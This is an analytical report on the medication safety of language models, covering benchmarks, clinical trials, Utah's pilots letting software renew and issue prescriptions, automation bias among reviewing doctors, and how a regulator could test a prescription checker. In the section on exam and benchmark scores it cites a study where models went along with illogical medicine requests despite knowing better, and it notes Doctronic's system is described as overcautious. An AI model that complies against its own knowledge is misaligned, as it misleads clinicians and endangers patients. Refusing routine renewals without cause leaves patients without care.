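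*WHBench* also has one of the few results on monitoring, which accounts for about a third of preventable medication harm. The best model adequately covered follow-up and alternatives in 65% of its answers, and the worst in none. Most other medication benchmarks test the choice of a drug or dose and provide little evidence on whether a model would recommend follow-up, such as a blood test after three months.

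### An older test with scores below guessing

*RxSafeBench*, a November 2025 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, produced some of the worst scores in this field. It contains 2,443 simulated consultations, each followed by a choice of three drugs. One is irrelevant to the patient's illness, one is effective and safe, and one treats the illness but is unsafe for the patient. The unsafe drug is contraindicated in 1,063 cases and causes an interaction in 1,380.

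The best of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59% on contraindications and 38% on interactions. The average score on interactions was 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three options. With 1,380 questions, random guessing would usually score within 2.5 percentage points of 33%. The other seven models all scored below that range, too low to be explained by bad luck.

A model can score worse than random guessing because it can match drugs to the conditions they treat. Picking at random among the safe, unsafe and irrelevant drugs gives the right answer a third of the time. A model that can make this match would almost always reject the irrelevant drug, and would score about 50% by picking at random between the other two. To score only 28%, it has to pick the unsafe drug about 72% of the time.

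Zhao and colleagues built each consultation around the unsafe drug, so it fits the symptoms well. A model that matches drugs to illnesses but ignores the patient's other medicines will pick it repeatedly, and a doctor in a hurry might make the same mistake.

However, the answer key is weak. Zhao and colleagues gathered drug information from medical websites and treated a drug as safe if its entry did not list the risk in the case. But the entry might be incomplete, or the drug might be unsuitable for another reason. Some listed interactions may be so minor that a doctor would sensibly prescribe the usual drug anyway. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (December 2025) notes that reviewers had found inaccurate or clinically irrelevant material in earlier interaction datasets.

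GPT-4 scored the cases for quality, including whether the drug marked as safe was appropriate, and the highest-scoring cases went into the benchmark. But when GPT-4 was tested on the benchmark, it chose that drug in only 30% of the interaction cases, so its quality scores are weak evidence that the answer key is correct.

Mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain the whole result. Models that always chose the truly safe drug would average 28% only if 72% of the key were wrong. The models' age is a more serious objection, because the newest one tested dates from January 2025.

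### Newer models

Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, cite an earlier study with even worse results, in which ChatGPT adjusted doses correctly for only 16.7% of patients with kidney problems.

Progress since then has been large but uneven. On *RxEval*, F1 rose from 58.9 for GPT-4o to 71.8 for GPT-5, but only to 71.9 for GPT-5.4. On the paired questions of Hou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.9%, up from 44.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, down from 63.4% for GPT-5. Extra medical training doesn't reliably help either. It raised one model's score on the paired questions from 33% to 51%, but never added more than 2.2 points of F1 on *RxEval*.

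None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026. Those models are very probably better at most medication tasks, but a maker that updates its product shouldn't assume the new version is safer with medicines.

The lag is longer for randomised trials, the strongest kind of evidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers published up to June 2026. Among randomised trials that named their model, the median age of the model at publication was 21 months. This was largely due to the choice of model, since 62% of those trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

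### Where models have reduced errors

A language model that makes medication errors may still be worth using if it prevents more errors than it causes. People make these errors too, so the useful comparison is with current care.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) compares 18 models, all from May 2025 or earlier, with licensed pharmacists at finding errors in prescriptions. The leading models matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. The comparison doesn't show how well a pharmacist and a model would do together, though they would gain most from working together if they missed different errors.

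*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (2024) provides more direct evidence from a working pharmacy. It describes a tool at Amazon Pharmacy that turns a doctor's prescription into instructions for the patient's label, using a small language model and fixed pharmacy rules. While the pharmacy tested it, near misses, meaning errors that staff caught before the medicine reached the patient, fell by 33%. The tool did one narrow job, and the rules limited what the model could write.

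The largest studies come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. The clinician decides whether to act on a warning, and patients never see the tool. The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. They estimated that it would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

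A randomised trial tested whether fewer errors made patients healthier. It ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics with 9,691 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Reviewers who did not know which officers had used the tool judged that those who had used it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics was also lower, according to ReachMD.

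The patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hospital admissions and deaths were similar in the two groups.

Treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit, so the tool could still be useful despite this result. With roughly 4,850 patients in each group, chance alone could shift the difference in failure rates by about 0.6 percentage points either way, and by more if some clinicians' patients generally did better than others'. If the tool cut failures by 13%, matching the fall in treatment errors, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a change well within that margin. Two weeks is also too short to reveal most harm from long-term medicines, such as gradual kidney damage.

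### Exam scores, benchmark scores and patient harm

Exams mainly measure what a model knows. Stanford HAI, a research institute, compares judging a medical model by its exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. A medication benchmark measures whether the model can apply its knowledge to a particular patient. A wrong answer on a benchmark is not a medication error, because nobody has prescribed or taken anything, so benchmark scores don't measure how often models harm patients.

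It is well established that language models can know a fact and still fail to apply it. The commercial models' results on *RxEval* show this, as does the NHS study, where failures of judgement outnumbered factual ones by six to one. *When helpfulness backfires*, a study from October 2025, found that models often went along with illogical requests about medicines even when they knew enough to recognise the mistake, for instance that a brand-name drug and its generic version are the same medicine. A test limited to matching brand names with generic ones would have missed this.

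The second premise is therefore true if "general requirements" means a good overall score on medical questions. A regulator could not tell from that score whether a model overlooks an allergy in a long record or approves a second dose too soon.

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to harm, which also depends on how serious each mistake is and whether anyone catches it. Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 prescriptions and gets the dose wrong in 200. Doctors correct 90% of these, so 20 reach patients, and if one in ten of those causes harm, two patients are harmed. A newer assistant gets only 100 doses wrong, but its mistakes look more plausible and doctors correct only 60% of them. Forty reach patients and, at the same rate, four patients are harmed, twice as many as with the older assistant.

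Researchers seldom measure harm from medical language models. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 evaluations published up to January 2025. Of these, 143 covered accuracy, 23 covered control of harmful information and 20 covered management of high-risk uses. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the papers they examined used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. On medication safety, Normand and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found only one study in a real clinical setting.

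Harm from medicines is uncommon enough that a trial may need tens of thousands of patients to detect a change in it, but researchers can get closer to measuring it than they would by grading a model's answers or reviewing clinical notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a model. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A study like this can show whether the model's advice suited the patient, which a reviewer who sees only the notes cannot fully judge.

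## Whether software may prescribe and what human review adds

How likely anyone is to catch a model's mistake depends partly on how much the software leaves for a person to do.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Suppose the woman taking methotrexate for arthritis has a blood test that shows her kidneys are getting weaker. Software that informs gives facts about the drug, such as that the kidneys remove it from the body, and her doctor works out what this means for her. Software that recommends suggests an action for her, such as halving the dose, but the doctor still decides and writes the order. Software that drafts for approval completes the order, but an authorised person must approve it before it is sent. Software that issues orders sends them to the pharmacy without a person's approval, which is autonomous prescribing.

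Software is drafting a prescription if a doctor must approve it before it is sent, and issuing one if it can be sent without her approval. A system that shows a doctor every order and sends it after 24 hours unless she objects is issuing, as is one whose orders a doctor reviews the following week. A system that requires approval is still drafting if the doctor approves 60 orders with one click at the end of the day, though her patients are hardly safer than if the software had sent the orders itself. A pharmacist's check does not turn issuing into drafting, because pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions too.

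WHO's principle of human control rules out software issuing prescriptions if a person must make each decision, but allows it if people only have to set the rules, watch the results and be able to stop the system. In the full text of its 2021 guidance, WHO suggests that clinicians should be able to override AI systems and that people should be able to restrict and reverse a machine's autonomy, which fits the second reading better. However, a prescribing mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it before the patient takes the drug, for example while the pharmacy can still cancel an uncollected order.

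### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah was the first American state to authorise software to renew prescriptions. It signed an agreement with Doctronic, an online health company, in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service opened to patients around the start of 2026.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions in the US. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It can then renew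 the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The original list had 192 entries. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Methotrexate, warfarin, insulin and lithium were never on the list. But it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can build up when the kidneys fail, and lisinopril and spironolactone, which together can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms.

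The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors employed by Doctronic approve the first 250 patients' renewals before these are sent to a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check a monthly sample of 5–10%. In the terms used above, the software drafts in the first phase and issues in the other two. The state later made the first phase harder to complete by requiring each group of medicines to advance separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Deseret News (2026) reports that there are nine groups.

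The state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase, but it did not settle the board's objection to the later phases, for which the state relied on Doctronic demonstrating safety first. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the state.

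### What the renewal pilot has found

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from company data that local journalists obtained and radio station KUER published. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there was a safety concern and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. The company reports 97% agreement between its AI and doctors, and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its results for the state.

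Utah's pilot has completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. Its results so far are therefore mostly evidence about software that drafts for a doctor, even though Fortune (2026) described the pilot at its launch as "no doctor required".

The 13 flagged cases are hard to turn into a rate because it is unclear how many renewals the doctors reviewed. If they reviewed only the completed ones, the rate is a little over 2%, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, it is about 0.6%. A flag also doesn't mean that a patient was harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incident and rated the disagreements it had seen as "minor-to-moderate"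 risk at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because doctors approve most renewals. If doctors would refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss every dangerous case. Doctronic's system doesn't approve everything, and *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, describes it as generally overcautious. The slides also report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other, which is a fairer comparison, but easy cases can inflate that result too. A more useful figure would be the share of renewals that doctors would refuse but the software approves.

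The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. The state presumably did, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in mid-November.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives nearly the same terms, except that the second stage covers 500 patients, with daily reviews. The state's description of such pilots is stricter. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first, and this approval can end only after the software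 shows at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases". The state also requires a later monthly audit of at least 10%.

The app uses photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can choose only from treatment plans that people approved in advance. These plans include creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no tablets. The app must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

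Nolla's software does more than Doctronic's, since it assesses the patient and picks the drug. But its mistakes are probably less dangerous, because the wrong acne cream usually causes sore skin, while the wrong dose of apixaban can cause a fatal bleed. A regulator that loosened its rules only for "mere renewals" would be ignoring the differences in risk between drugs.

Utah has also authorised Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines. Its software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. A third renewal service, August AI, had not started by early October.

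### What a run without errors can prove

Each pilot reduces human review after a fixed number of cases. Suppose doctors check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong. If the software errs at a true rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

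*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 418 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true error rate may be much lower. For acne creams, 100 cases without an error may be enough to proceed, because even a 3% error rate would seldom cause serious harm.

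Rare, severe harm is harder to detect in a pilot. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious bleed. The chance of seeing at least one such bleed is about 5% in 500 renewals and 12% in 1,250, so a pilot of either size would very probably record none. If the service then handled a million renewals a year, it would cause about 100 serious bleeds annually. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without a bleed. Somebody would also have to follow the patients, since a doctor who reviews the renewal the next day would not learn about a bleed a month later.

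The calculation assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. Clean renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets would be little evidence about blood thinners, so Utah was right to count each group of medicines separately. But the groups are still broad. Apixaban is in the same group as low-dose aspirin, so all 250 clean renewals could in principle be for aspirin. Results from an old version of the model are also weaker evidence about a new one.

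The pilots don't require a perfect record. Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It could pass with four disagreements in the first 250, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%, and nine in the next 1,000, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1.6%. Some disagreements will be differences of preference, but others could be dangerous errors.

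Random sampling also often misses rare mistakes. If the software makes ten bad renewals in a month and doctors check 10% of all renewals, there is a 35% chance that they see none of the ten. With a 5% sample, the chance is 60%.

### How often reviewers catch the mistake

Experiments on automation bias suggest that a doctor's judgement is not independent once she has seen the software's answer. If the software got 3% of orders wrong and the doctor independently overlooked 3% of those errors, fewer than one bad order in 1,000 would reach a patient, but the experiments suggest that the real figure would be far higher.

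The most direct evidence is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for simulated patients. The system gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In the simpler cases, correct alerts reduced the share of prescribing errors that students missed by 38 percentage points compared with no alerts. When the system failed to flag a real error, students missed it 33 points more often than students working without the system. About two thirds of students acted on false alerts. Interruptions and harder cases made no clear difference to automation bias.

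On those figures, a system that was right only about half the time would still reduce the total number of missed errors, leaving aside false alerts. The experiment is therefore a good argument for using decent software, but it also suggests that human review is a weak safeguard, because people were least careful when the software was wrong.

Computer advice influences experienced doctors too. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in *Automation bias* (2014), gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each. After making a first choice in each scenario, the doctors saw computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. The advice improved prescribing overall, but the doctors introduced about two errors for every five they corrected.

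Those systems were simple simulations. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested something closer to drafting with a language model. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. If doctors missed the same share of errors in prescriptions, and an assistant made errors in 3% of its orders, about 2% of its orders would reach patients with an error. Prescriptions probably get more attention than messages, so the real figure may well be lower.

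Training may not stop doctors from relying on a model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received model advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received correct advice scored 85%. Real products are wrong much less often, which could make doctors trust them more.

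A reviewer contributes most when she has information that the software lacks. The patient's own doctor may remember that the patient fell last month or had a poor result on her last kidney test. A company doctor who has never met the patient and reads only the chatbot's interview contributes judgement but no new facts. It would also help if reviewers recorded their own decisions before seeing the software's, at least in some cases, because agreement rates would then better reflect independent judgement.

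### State and federal powers in the United States

States decide who may practise medicine, so Utah can set aside its own rules. For Doctronic, it agreed not to penalise the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxed several duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep a medical record for each patient. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they did not make. That promise seems to conflict with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public statement that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched".

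Utah cannot waive the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Utah therefore has every renewal issued under a doctor's licence, either with the doctor's direct approval or through a protocol that doctors set. This approach has some precedent, since nurses and pharmacists have long renewed medicines under doctors' standing protocols. But nurses and pharmacists hold their own licences and can use their judgement when a protocol doesn't fit, so it is uncertain whether a court would accept the comparison.

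The wording of the federal device rules also covers a service that issues prescriptions. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a device that needed FDA's permission before the pilot began. FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots exclude controlled substances, so the federal rules that require prescribers of those drugs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration do not apply.

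The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. This would remove the legal doubt and add a federal check that Utah's pilots lack. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 is broader and would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

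### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China has taken the opposite approach for online care. In 2022, the National Health Commission and the traditional medicine authority issued trial rules on supervising internet diagnosis and treatment. The rules require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. They forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and AI software may not stand in for the doctor during the consultation. Although labelled "trial", the rules are binding on medical institutions nationwide. In early 2025, the health insurance authority in Hunan province repeated the ban in a notice to pharmacies.

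Doctronic's later phases would clearly break these rules. Its first phase might break them too, because the software generates the renewal and the doctor only approves it. Software that warns a doctor about a drug interaction in an order she has written would be acceptable, since she remains the author. It is less clear whether the rules would allow software to propose a drug and dose that the doctor then types in herself. The resulting order is the same as if she had approved a draft, although typing it may give her a moment to think.

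The Chinese rule is easier to enforce than a general duty of human control. It guarantees that a doctor takes part, but not that she checks properly. A doctor who copies every suggestion formally complies, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many would miss the software's errors. Under the rule, China also gives up any benefit from safe automatic renewals and any evidence about them from its own patients.

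### Is autonomous prescribing worth the risk?

Supporters of autonomous prescribing argue mainly that it would improve access to care. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of her blood pressure tablets, and a $4 renewal at midnight could prevent that. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, so the renewal also saves money for patients who pay themselves. Doctronic also cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed adds $100 billion to $300 billion a year to direct US health spending.

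This argument supports letting software draft prescriptions almost as well as it supports letting software issue them. If software conducts the interview and prepares the order, a doctor can approve it quickly from anywhere in the state. Letting software issue the prescription removes only the doctor's approval, though that approval costs money and may make the patient wait until morning. Nobody has yet shown that Utah's pilot made patients take their medicines more reliably, and the high cost of missed medicines doesn't prove that the renewal process causes patients to miss them.

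The other attraction of software is consistency. It can ask every patient about side effects and new medicines, whereas busy clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact. But it also repeats its mistakes, so a faulty rule about potassium endangers everyone who renews spironolactone through it, rather than just one careless doctor's patients. The company can correct the rule for everyone at once, but only if somebody notices the pattern. Language models also aren't always consistent. In the NHS study, the model gave different answers about some patients on a second run.

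Critics worry most about patient information the software can't access. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 noted that Utah's public documents do not show that Doctronic's system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Several drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) similarly said that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril and the AI can't.

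In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that clinicians also renew medicines on limited information. The comparison is fair in that clinicians don't perform a full examination before every refill. It is weaker for drugs that need blood tests, because a patient's regular practice can usually look up the last result, though it doesn't always do so. The state has since listed better access to health records among its improvements to the pilot.

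A renewal also gives a clinician a chance to see the patient. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed. Utah's limit on renewals without a visit partly addresses this concern, provided the limit is shorter than the time the particular drug takes to cause harm.

Others fear that narrow permissions will expand. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of the roughly 190 medicines low risk but warns about "scope creep". Utah went from renewals to new prescriptions within a year, and its slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals. Each pilot needs its own agreement, and the state can end one at any time, so expansion isn't automatic. Whether expansion is justified depends on the evidence from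 earlier pilots, which is still limited.

The case for letting software prescribe is stronger for some drugs than for others. Letting it renew a nasal spray for hay fever is easy to defend, because the patient can report everything that matters and a mistake does little damage. The decision to renew spironolactone or apixaban may depend on a blood result that the patient doesn't know. Until the software can read that result and refuse to renew when it is missing or out of date, someone who can read it should approve the renewal first.

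## How a regulator could test a medication tool before approval

Utah has tested its prescribing software on patients, with doctors checking its work less over time, but a regulator could learn a lot about a medication tool before any patient depends on it. No regulator seems to have published a full test procedure for such tools, though most of the methods already exist. Suppose a British company wants to sell an LLM that checks new prescriptions in general practice for drug interactions and for doses that are unsuitable for the patient's kidney function.

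### A narrow statement of use

The company first has to state exactly what the tool does. It might write that the tool reads the patient's record when a doctor, nurse or pharmacist in a general practice writes a new prescription, and warns that person before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. It might add that the tool covers patients of all ages, but doesn't check allergies or repeat prescriptions, or suggest a replacement drug.

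The regulator also needs to test the tool's exclusions. A doctor who sees no warning may assume that the tool has checked for allergies, so the screen should list what it checked. An LLM can also perform tasks outside its purpose. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), TORTUS, an AI scribe in the UK's regulatory sandbox, produced some possibly out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. If the prescription checker began to suggest replacement drugs, nobody would have tested those suggestions.

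### Grading the hazards

The company and the regulator then list what could go wrong and how badly. A common scale for medication errors is the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body. It has nine categories. Suppose the tool fails to warn a doctor who prescribes trimethoprim to the woman on weekly methotrexate:

| Category | Meaning | What might happen to her |
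|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | The hospital supplies her methotrexate, so it is missing from the record the tool reads |
| B | An error happens but doesn't reach the patient | The pharmacist notices the combination |
| C | The error reaches the patient without harm | She takes one tablet and stops |
| D | The patient needs monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm | She needs extra blood tests, which are normal |
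| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | She needs treatment for mouth ulcers |
| F | Temporary harm that needs a hospital stay | She goes into hospital with a low blood count |
| G | Permanent harm | An infection damages her kidneys for good |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | She needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | She dies of the infection |

The index grades errors by their outcome, but the same mistake can end in any category, depending on luck and on who notices it. The index therefore needs some adapting for a product that nobody has used yet. A regulator could grade each hazard by the worst outcome that is reasonably likely if nobody catches it, and separately estimate how often the hazard occurs. In the UK sandbox, experts also preferred a combination of frequency and severity to a single precision score.

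Under this approach, the methotrexate hazard belongs in category I, while a slightly high dose of an antihistamine might cause only drowsiness. The list should also include false warnings, because a doctor who believes one may withhold an antibiotic from a patient who needs it. The regulator could call a prescription "seriously wrong" if its worst likely outcome is category F or above.

### Building the test cases

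Some kidney cases should include patients for whom two common measures disagree. Laboratories usually report an estimated filtration rate, adjusted to a standard body size. The dosing instructions for some drugs use creatinine clearance instead, which doctors estimate from age, weight and the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For a woman aged 85 who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine level of 85 µmol/L, it is:

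(140 − 85) × 45 × 1.04 / 85 ≈ 30 ml/min

The test patient's laboratory report would show a kidney filtration rate of about 54. Patients with an irregular heartbeat usually take 20 mg of the blood thinner rivaroxaban a day, but 15 mg if their creatinine clearance is below 50. A tool that used the laboratory's figure instead of her creatinine clearance, which is below 50, would accept the 20 mg dose and raise her risk of bleeding.

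Adult formulas for kidney function don't work for children. Doctors usually estimate children's kidney function using height, so some test records for children should leave out the height or give a weight from two years ago. The tool should report that the information is missing or out of date. During pregnancy, the kidneys filter far more blood and creatinine falls, so a creatinine result that would be normal in other women can be a sign of kidney disease.

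Drug combinations are hard to check for patients on many medicines because the number of combinations grows quickly. A new drug for someone who already takes 12 creates 12 new pairs and 66 new groups of three. Some groups of three are more dangerous than any pair within them. For example, lisinopril, a diuretic and ibuprofen together can cause sudden kidney failure, and software that checks only pairs may underestimate the danger.

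The test should also include every drug on the local list of approved medicines, under the names and strengths that local doctors use. A tool that doesn't recognise a drug's name may give no warning, and the doctor would see the same result as for a safe prescription. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap*, treat agreement with a hospital's own policies as a separate part of accuracy.

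The test needs enough cases from each group. If the tool catches 180 of 200 planted serious errors, or 90%, its true sensitivity is probably between 85% and 94%. If 30 of those errors involve pregnant women and it catches 27, that is also 90%, but its true sensitivity for pregnant women could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Some cases should also come in pairs that differ by one fact, like those of Hou and colleagues, to detect a tool that warns about a drug regardless of who takes it.

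The company should not write the test or see it in advance. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) recommends this independence for datasets that test diagnostic software, and warns that a poorly governed dataset can go out of date or become a test that developers merely train for. Pharmacists should mark the answers. In the pilot that the report describes, Philips used an LLM to generate 4,000 radiology reports and tried having an LLM judge them, which raised concern that one model would reinforce another's mistakes. An LLM could still mark the answers first if pharmacists checked a good share of its marks.

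### Repeated runs and reworded records

Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health*, note that an LLM can answer the same question differently even when its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, is zero, so one run per case is not enough. Researchers have rarely tested for this inconsistency. Matsuoka and colleagues found that only 17 of 247 evaluations measured robustness, which in their scheme includes consistency.

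A tool with 90% sensitivity might catch the same nine errors in ten on every run, or it might catch each error on 90% of runs. In the first case, a second run adds nothing, and the company has to find out what the missed errors have in common. In the second case, running the tool twice and warning the doctor if either run finds a problem would raise sensitivity to 99%, provided the runs were independent. But if false alarms were also independent between runs, specificity would fall from 85% to 72%.

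The doctor doesn't write the prompt in this product, so the wording varies mostly in the patient's record. Testers could replace "stage 4 kidney disease" with "CKD 4", swap brand and generic names, or move methotrexate from the top of the medicines list to the bottom. None of these changes should alter the warning.

Connecting the model to a trusted reference may reduce errors and make its answers more consistent. In the British pilot, AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to SmartGuideline, a model that looks up official treatment guidelines before it answers. The MHRA reports no cases of invented content, compared with 23 from a baseline model, and very similar answers to repeated prompts. This is a good result, but finding none in 436 answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%. Answering a question about a guideline is also easier than finding a hazard in a messy record.

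### Pharmacists and older software as the comparison

General practices already have software that checks prescriptions against fixed rules. To learn what the LLM adds, the regulator should test pharmacists, the rule-based software and the LLM on the same cases.

Suppose the rule-based checker catches 130 of 200 serious errors and the LLM catches 180, including 120 of the same ones. Using both would catch 190. Replacing the checker with the LLM would catch 60 more errors but miss 10 that the checker caught. Those 10 could be among the worst, because a fixed rule about methotrexate and trimethoprim triggers an alert every time both drugs are on the list. A regulator could reasonably require, as a condition of approval, that fixed rules stay in place for the deadliest combinations.

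Pharmacists are also an imperfect standard. Octopath, a program in the British sandbox, looks for dividing cells in tissue samples. It found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. Some of the LLM's apparent false alarms could be errors that the pharmacists missed. When the tool and the pharmacists disagree, a separate panel should decide which answer is correct without knowing which came from the tool.

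### What false alarms do to the doctor

Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and practices use it on 10,000 new prescriptions, of which 2% are seriously wrong. It catches 180 of the 200 seriously wrong prescriptions and misses 20. It also raises false alarms on 15% of the other 9,800, or 1,470 prescriptions, so about 11% of its 1,650 warnings are correct.

A practice that writes 100 new prescriptions a day would see 16 or 17 warnings, fewer than two of them correct. If each warning takes a minute to read, doctors would spend about nine minutes for every serious error the tool finds. That time would be well spent if they kept reading the warnings, but people who see mostly false warnings start to dismiss them all, which is called alert fatigue. Doctors already override most of the warnings from many older systems.

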